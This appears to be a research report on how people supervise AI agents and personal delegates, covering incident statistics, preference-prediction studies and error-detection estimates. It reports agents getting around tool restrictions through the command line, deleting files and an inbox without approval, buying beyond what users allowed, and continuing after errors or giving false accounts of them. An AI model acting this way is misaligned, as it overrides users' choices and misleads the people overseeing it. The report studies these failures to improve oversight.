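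The 80 reports involving auto-approve make up 28% of the total, and a quarter of Claude Code sessions in 2026 started with prompts bypassed. Those shares would be about equal if auto-approve were no riskier than manual approval, so the reports don't show that it makes damage more likely. The comparison is crude because the reports cover other products and earlier years, and some describe only potential damage. To estimate the risk of auto-approve, researchers need to know how often people use it without incident.

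Zhong and colleagues did not identify user review as a cause in the other 185 reports. Across the whole set, mistakes by the AI model contributed to 168 reports and failures of the surrounding software to 218. In 77 cases, the agent could get around a restriction because the software applied it to some tools but not to the command line. A user in one of these cases might have refused an action when asked, and the agent might then have done the same thing another way.

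Where the reports made it clear when users learned of the harm, 83% noticed at once. This may overstate how well inspection afterwards works, because people can report only damage they know about. Security researchers revealed most of the cases in which the victim never noticed. Noticing quickly didn't always help. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the damage could not be fully repaired.

Agents often did not acknowledge their own mistakes. In 68% of the reports where the agent's reaction was known, it continued as though nothing had gone wrong, and in another 11% it gave a false account of what had happened. A user who reads only the agent's daily summary might therefore miss the errors she is checking for.

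### An inbox deleted after weeks of good performance

An incident from early 2026 may be an example of the reliability paradox. Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, had been trying out OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on the user's own computer. In February, she wrote on X that it had begun deleting messages from her real inbox. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

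Yue wrote that the same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, and that this had made her overconfident. But she had still told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. Her real inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation, and in doing so it lost the instruction to wait.

The missing approval was therefore a software failure. If the agent had shown her the list, she would probably have refused, since she objected as soon as she saw what was happening. She eventually stopped the agent, but it had already deleted some messages. Zhong and colleagues found 28 reports of agents similarly losing an instruction when a long session was condensed. A separate program could hold every deletion until the user confirmed it, without depending on the agent's memory.

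Reliability did affect an earlier decision: weeks of success with a small inbox led Yue to give the agent access to her real one. Those weeks were good evidence that the agent could handle a small inbox, but they could not reveal a fault that appeared only in a large one. A user can be careful about every action and still give a delegate too much power because it did well on easier work.

Other incidents divide similarly. The first and last in the table come from Zhong and colleagues, and the middle two come from interviews by Salerno and colleagues.

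| What happened | Could the user have reviewed it? | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| A user turned off protection against deletion so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and it later deleted 90% of the project | Yes, until the user turned off the protection | Access, and review given up |
| A user let an agent into a whole workspace to change one project, and it changed others too | Afterwards, by looking at the changes | Access |
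| An agent stopped asking after the user refused several requests, but went on working | The user did review, and refused | Possibly software |
| An agent tried to delete a file named "~" and erased the user's home folder, which that symbol also stands for | Only if a prompt appeared and the user knew the symbol's other meaning | The agent's command |

In the third case, the user could not tell whether the agent had broken the restriction or found a permitted way around it. Salerno and colleagues propose letting users rule out a whole approach as well as a single action. A user might refuse to pay for a particular hotel because she doesn't want to make the trip. If the delegate can't tell whether she is rejecting the trip or just the hotel, it may suggest another hotel, and she might approve the trip by reflex each time it asks.

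The account of the deleted project comes closest to showing a user giving up review. But Zhong and colleagues did not record how well agents had performed before each incident, so the user may have turned off the protection out of trust or because it was in the way. Evidence of the agent's errors might have changed the user's mind if trust was the reason. If the protection was in the way, a version that let the agent delete the duplicates but asked again about everything else would have been more useful.

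## How the problem differs for purchases, calendars and messages

A personal delegate is less likely to make an obvious mistake, as a coding agent does when it deletes a project, than to competently do something its user would not have chosen. Neither Meta nor OpenAI appears to have published how often Muse or Dots misjudges what its user wants. The closest research tests how well language models predict particular people's answers.

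### How well a model can predict one person

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk with 1,052 Americans for two hours each. They then gave each transcript to a language model, which answered 177 survey questions as that person. Its answers matched the person's own 69% of the time, so it was wrong about nearly a third of them. When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated their earlier answers 81% of the time. The study's best-known figure, 85%, is the model's 69% relative to that 81%, not the share of answers the model got right.

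A revised version of *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* reports an accuracy of 83% for models that had the interviews and 74% for models that had only demographic facts. Much of the accuracy therefore came from traits a person shares with millions of others.

In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), "digital twins," models given each person's answers to hundreds of earlier questions, predicted people's answers 88% as accurately as people repeated their own. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies. On a measure that gives partial credit for near misses, the twins scored 74.8%, the same model without any information about the person scored 73.4%, and random answers scored 62.9%. The correlation between the twins' answers and the people's averaged only 0.20, so the twins were poor at predicting who would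 answer high or low.

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) explains how a model can agree closely with people on average and still miss what sets one person apart. Most people's answers to a question are fairly close to the average answer, so a model that predicts the average for everyone is rarely far off. The paper compares the models in four datasets with this strategy.

| Dataset | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of the average answer | Variation between people that the model accounted for |
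|---|---|---|---|
| The 19 new studies | 75.8% | 76.9% | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | 72.7% | 75.6% | 5.3% |
| A political survey | 75.3% | 76.6% | 10.8% |
| Social science experiments | 71.4% | 73.3% | 1.8% |

The average answer did better every time. People's inconsistency explains only part of this. In one dataset, participants answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61% of the variation between people was stable. Most of the stable part was specific to the question. For example, someone may like jazz more than most people do and cilantro less, and neither preference can be inferred from her general character. The model recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, while the person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%.

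A delegate should be much better at predicting choices its user has made before than new ones. For example, it has much better evidence about which milk she usually buys than about whether she wants to speak at a cousin's wedding.

A longer conversation with the user may not help much. Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, had an AI interview 46 adults for an hour each, then used a model to predict how they would resolve 25 dilemmas. The model was right 40.0% of the time with the full interview and 39.2% without it. Always predicting the majority answer would have been right 40.7% of the time. For 85% of the wrong predictions, an AI auditor found nothing in the interview that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives, so a more capable model would have had no evidence to use either.

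Shopping is closer to what delegates do. *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026) tested whether browsing records can predict which of 11 broad product categories 27 real shoppers will look in next. When asked directly, Claude Opus 4.6 named half of the categories the shoppers went on to look in, and 56% of the categories it named were correct.

These error rates are far higher than a good delegate's, because the questions are much harder than most chores. Nearly anyone would confirm a dentist's appointment or reorder toothpaste, so a delegate can be right 99% of the time without knowing its user well.

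### Unusual choices and changes of mind

Suppose a woman wants the obvious thing in 99 cases out of 100. A delegate that always does the obvious thing will be 99% accurate overall, even though it gets every one of her unusual choices wrong.

It also makes the errors harder to catch. A reviewer looks for actions that seem odd, but this delegate goes wrong by doing something ordinary. Its right and wrong actions look alike, which in signal detection terms lowers the user's sensitivity as well as her willingness to object. But she often knows when she is about to depart from her usual behavior. If she has just changed jobs, fallen out with a friend or started a diet, she could review everything for a few weeks and catch far more errors than you would expect from her average review rate.

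A delegate can miss a recent change of mind even when it has the relevant facts. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on simulated users, each with six months of conversation. Some life events changed what a user wanted, so a user who became a chief executive might no longer want long philosophical discussions. The user mentioned the event but not the new preference. When the models answered wrongly, all 25 picked the outdated preference more often than they would have if their errors had been evenly spread.

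The best model got only 52.8% of the questions right, but this score doesn't estimate how often a delegate errs, because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five other models got wrong without the history. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised the accuracy of two of the newest models by 11 to 22 percentage points. A user who spends ten seconds telling her delegate that she has given up caffeine may therefore prevent more errors than she would catch by reading a month of orders.

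To make the simulation realistic, Li and colleagues also followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants listed six preferences that a planned experience might affect and rated them before and after it. In 17.5% of cases, at least two of the six ratings changed by three or more points on a seven-point scale within about two weeks. Because participants chose preferences they expected to be affected, most of their other preferences were probably steadier.

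A delegate also has to decide which changes will last. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) builds simulated users from social media activity and separates lasting preferences from interests that end with a trip or an event. The party food in last week's groceries is a temporary interest of this sort. The method treats a single contradictory action as noise and recognizes a change only when the contradiction repeats. That is sensible when most contradictions are accidents, but a delegate that learned this way would keep making the old choice for a while after every real change in the user's preferences.

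### Purchases

A writer who tested Muse had it arrange a recurring order of cookies. According to The News International's *Meta’s Muse AI took over real life tasks, here’s where it failed* (2026), the agent added unwanted same-day delivery fees, though it caught this itself before the order was canceled. If it hadn't, this would have been a typical silent error, in which the right cookies arrive but the user has paid perhaps $8 for faster delivery she didn't want.

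She is the first person who could notice the extra $8 fee, when the total appears on the approval screen. Her next chance is the card statement a few weeks later, where $8 is easy to miss. She probably can't get the fee back once the courier has delivered the order. If an item is wrong, though, she sees it when she opens the box and can usually return it.

Most of the writer's other problems with Muse were obvious. A school form required a Google login, a payment page timed out, and Muse could not see a discussion on WhatsApp. A user learns from such failures which chores her delegate can't finish, but she learns little about mistakes in the chores it does finish.

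An item can suit the user even when the delegate should ask before buying it. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) give the example of a shopper who dislikes stiff, narrow shoes and an agent that finds a discounted, wide sneaker. She might still want the agent to ask first if the sale is final, the price is high for her or reviewers disagree about the fit.

Fifteen people acted as such shoppers and marked how far they would let an agent go in up to 270 cases. Sixteen models often went further than these people would have allowed, and some bought the item even after reporting that the information about it was inadequate. The instructions encouraged this by telling the models that the user did not want to hear from them unless necessary, but people who delegate shopping may well say the same.

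The fifteen people also disagreed with one another. Given 30 to 40 of a person's judgments, a simple statistical model predicted the rest correctly about 79% of the time, which was better than any of the AI models. A delegate could learn from a few dozen such questions when its user wants to be asked, though it would still be wrong in about one case in five.

Most people don't yet want their delegate to buy things alone. Shimizu and colleagues cite a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks, but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase without them. Muse and Dots ask before they buy by default, so a user is more likely to read a purchase prompt carelessly than to never see one.

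If a delegate makes ten purchases a month and gets 1% of them wrong, it makes about one error a year.

### Calendars

Suppose the delegate has learned that its user skips the optional lunch talks at her office, so it declines the next one. The speaker at that talk is an old friend of hers, and this time she wanted to go.

The friend may be the first to notice that the user isn't in the audience. The user may never find out, or she may find out a day later, when a colleague mentions the talk. By then it is too late to attend, though she can still apologize.

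An error that adds or moves something is much easier to find. If the delegate moves a meeting to Friday at eight, the entry stays in the calendar until Friday, and someone's absence from the meeting will reveal the mistake if nothing else does. The harm depends on when she sees it. On Monday she can fix it with one message, but by Friday morning a colleague is already waiting. Checking the coming week every Sunday evening would catch most errors of this kind. It would not catch the lunch talk, because a declined invitation may leave nothing in the calendar. To catch that, she would need the delegate to list what it has turned down.

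An AI delegate that takes 20 calendar actions a week with a 1% error rate makes about one error every five weeks. Some of these errors may take effect without a prompt asking the user to confirm.

### Messages

A friend writes to the user that she has had an awful week and may not come on Saturday. The delegate answers, "No problem, see you next time!" The reply is polite and responds to what she said about Saturday, but the user would have phoned her.

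The friend reads the reply within minutes, before the user does, and may be the only person who ever reads it. She can tell that it is a little cold but not that it is wrong, because she doesn't know what the user would have written. The user does know but hasn't seen the reply, so the error stays hidden unless one of them brings it up. The friend may conclude that the user doesn't care much, and people rarely complain about that. If the user learns of the error later, she can explain, but her friend will already have read the message.

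Some messages have obvious consequences. In *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, an Associated Press story, Grantham-Philips (2026) describes how Matt Robb let Muse sell a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed to a deal and gave the buyer Robb's home address. When the buyer arrived outside late at night, Muse wrote, "Yep, I'm here!" Robb knew nothing about it. The buyer discovered the problem first, and Robb learned of it within a day only because the buyer had come to his house. According to Grantham-Philips, the two eventually made amends, but Robb can't take back his address. If the buyer had decided not to come, Robb might never have known that Muse had given it out.

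At 40 replies a day, an error rate of 1% means about 12 wrong replies a month, or one every two or three days. Reading every draft for ten seconds would take less than seven minutes a day. If time is worth $30 an hour and the reader has an 80% chance of noticing an error, then by the cost threshold checking is worthwhile when a wrong reply does more than about $10 of damage on average, though few people could say whether theirs do.

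### What experience teaches about each task

At these frequencies, a user should probably learn how reliable her delegate is with messages much sooner than with purchases. By the rule of three, she needs 300 faultless actions to be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%. That takes a little over a week of replies, 15 weeks of calendar actions or two and a half years of purchases. At an error rate of 1%, three in ten users would go a year without a faulty purchase.

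But this assumes she finds out about every error. Suppose instead that she reviews nothing and learns only of errors that come to light by themselves. In the table, the shares of errors that come to light are guesses based on the examples above.

| Task | Errors a year | Share that come to light | Errors she learns of | Error rate she sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 replies a day | 146 | 5% | 7 | 0.05% |
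| 20 calendar actions a week | 10 | 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 10 purchases a month | 1.2 | 80% | 1 | 0.8% |

The delegate is equally reliable at all three tasks, but it seems more than ten times as reliable with messages as with the other two. A user who relies on experience would stop checking messages first, although messages contain over 90% of the errors and are the hardest to take back. This would be true even if the user noticed one in four wrong replies.

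In an early review, *I Gave My Life Over to Meta’s A.I. Agent*, Tan (2026) had Muse do dozens of chores over two weeks and found it the most useful AI app he had ever used. His experience shows that the delegate is useful, but dozens of chores are too few to show whether it gets 1% or 3% of them wrong.

### When one wrong assumption causes many errors

This report has so far treated errors as independent, but a delegate's errors are more likely to come in runs because it acts repeatedly on the same assumptions about its user. If it wrongly assumes that she likes fast delivery, it may add the $8 fee to all ten of her purchases in a month. If it wrongly assumes that she avoids evenings out, it could decline a dinner, book a late call and turn down theater tickets.

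A clean record is weaker evidence when errors come in runs. A hundred correct grocery orders may all test the same assumption and reveal little about any other. The rule of three treats each order as an independent test, so it would make the user too confident.

Repetition can also help her. If she has a 30% chance of noticing the fee on any one order, she has a 97% chance of noticing it at least once in ten orders, and one correction could stop it for good. Her chances are probably lower in practice, because by the fifth order the fee looks normal. Repetition helps even less with messages, since each wrong reply may go to a different person, and none of them sees the pattern.

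*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how a delegate could acquire a false assumption without any mistake by its user. In one scenario, an assistant offers to decline future sales pitches without asking. One user agrees, and another changes the subject without answering. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it for the first user and ask the second.

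The tests covered four models with several memory systems. The best combination handled both users correctly in only 23% of the paired cases. An assistant also failed if it asked the user who had already agreed, so some of the failures were harmless. But one combination carried out 26% of the proposals that users had ignored, and this rose to 53% when the researchers gave it a fuller record of what the assistant had proposed. The fuller record made the problem worse because it did not include whether the user had agreed. Adding a record of what the user had accepted and a check before important actions improved the results. The models were small and inexpensive, so the leading delegates may do better.

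A delegate can also misjudge how much freedom its user wants it to have. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) points out that the right level of autonomy can differ between work and private life, and that an agent that misses this difference, or a later change, can repeat the same kind of error for months. Suppose a user tells her delegate to stop asking about routine emails to colleagues, and it stops asking about emails to her family as well. She no longer reviews the family emails, though she never chose this, so she also loses the chance to catch other errors in them.

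### How far the comparison with a control room holds

Most of the older research concerns people who supervise aircraft, power stations and factories. The user of an AI delegate differs from them in ways that should make her better at supervising. Her reviews are brief, so the vigilance decrement should hardly affect her. She also knows her own preferences directly, whereas an operator has to infer a reactor's state from gauges. Checking less is more often reasonable for her because she can return a jacket or move a meeting, while some operators' mistakes are permanent.

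In other respects, her position is worse. She is nearly always busy with something else, as were the people who missed the most failures in the flight simulations.

Control room engineers can set an alarm to sound when the pressure passes a limit, because they know the safe range in advance. Nobody can set a similar alarm for a delegate doing something its user wouldn't have wanted, because that alarm would depend on another prediction of the user's wishes. A delegate could still flag the predictions it is least sure of, but it will sometimes be confidently wrong.

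Users can learn of some calendar and purchase errors without an alarm. A colleague waiting in an empty meeting room will call, and a wrong parcel on the doorstep is hard to miss. Messages have no such backup, are the hardest to reverse, and are so numerous that the user will probably be busy when most go out. The old research on missed failures therefore seems to apply most closely to messages and least to purchases, where the user gets a prompt, a receipt and a parcel. Even for purchases, it would apply to small extras such as the delivery fee, which the user wouldn't notice from opening the parcel.

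### Whether a late reviewer remembers what she wanted

A user who checks her delegate's work at the end of the month has to judge each action by what she wanted when the delegate took it. Research on survey answers suggests this could be difficult. Participants in a study by Park and colleagues changed their answers to about one question in five when asked again two weeks later. In a retest that Ahn and colleagues analyzed, 39% of the variation between people's answers did not persist for four weeks.

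Opinions on social questions probably shift more easily than wishes about groceries. But when errors are rare, even a little inconsistency in users' judgments can produce more false complaints than real ones. Suppose a delegate carries out 1,000 actions and gets 10 wrong, and that two weeks later its user misjudges 2% of the right actions and 2% of the wrong ones. She would correctly reject nearly all of the 10 wrong actions but also about 20 that she would have approved at the time. Two thirds of her complaints would be unfounded, and the delegate's error rate would appear to be 3% instead of 1%. Developers who ask users to review old actions, as in the rougher trial described earlier, would face the same problem.

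Late review works better when the user's reason is a lasting fact. She will still know in December that she took her son to school on Fridays in October. She will find it harder to judge the reply to her friend, because she would have to remember how worried she was that evening. Later events can also mislead her. If she enjoyed the dinner she had hoped to avoid, she may no longer count the acceptance as an error. If her tastes have changed, she may blame the delegate for a choice that was right at the time.

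A delegate could avoid the problem by occasionally asking the user what she wants before showing her what it would have done. Her answer would not depend on her memory or the delegate's suggestion. Measuring a 1% error rate this way would take hundreds of questions, so asking one a day would give a rough figure after a year. But this method would be one of the few ways to find wrong replies that recipients never mention.
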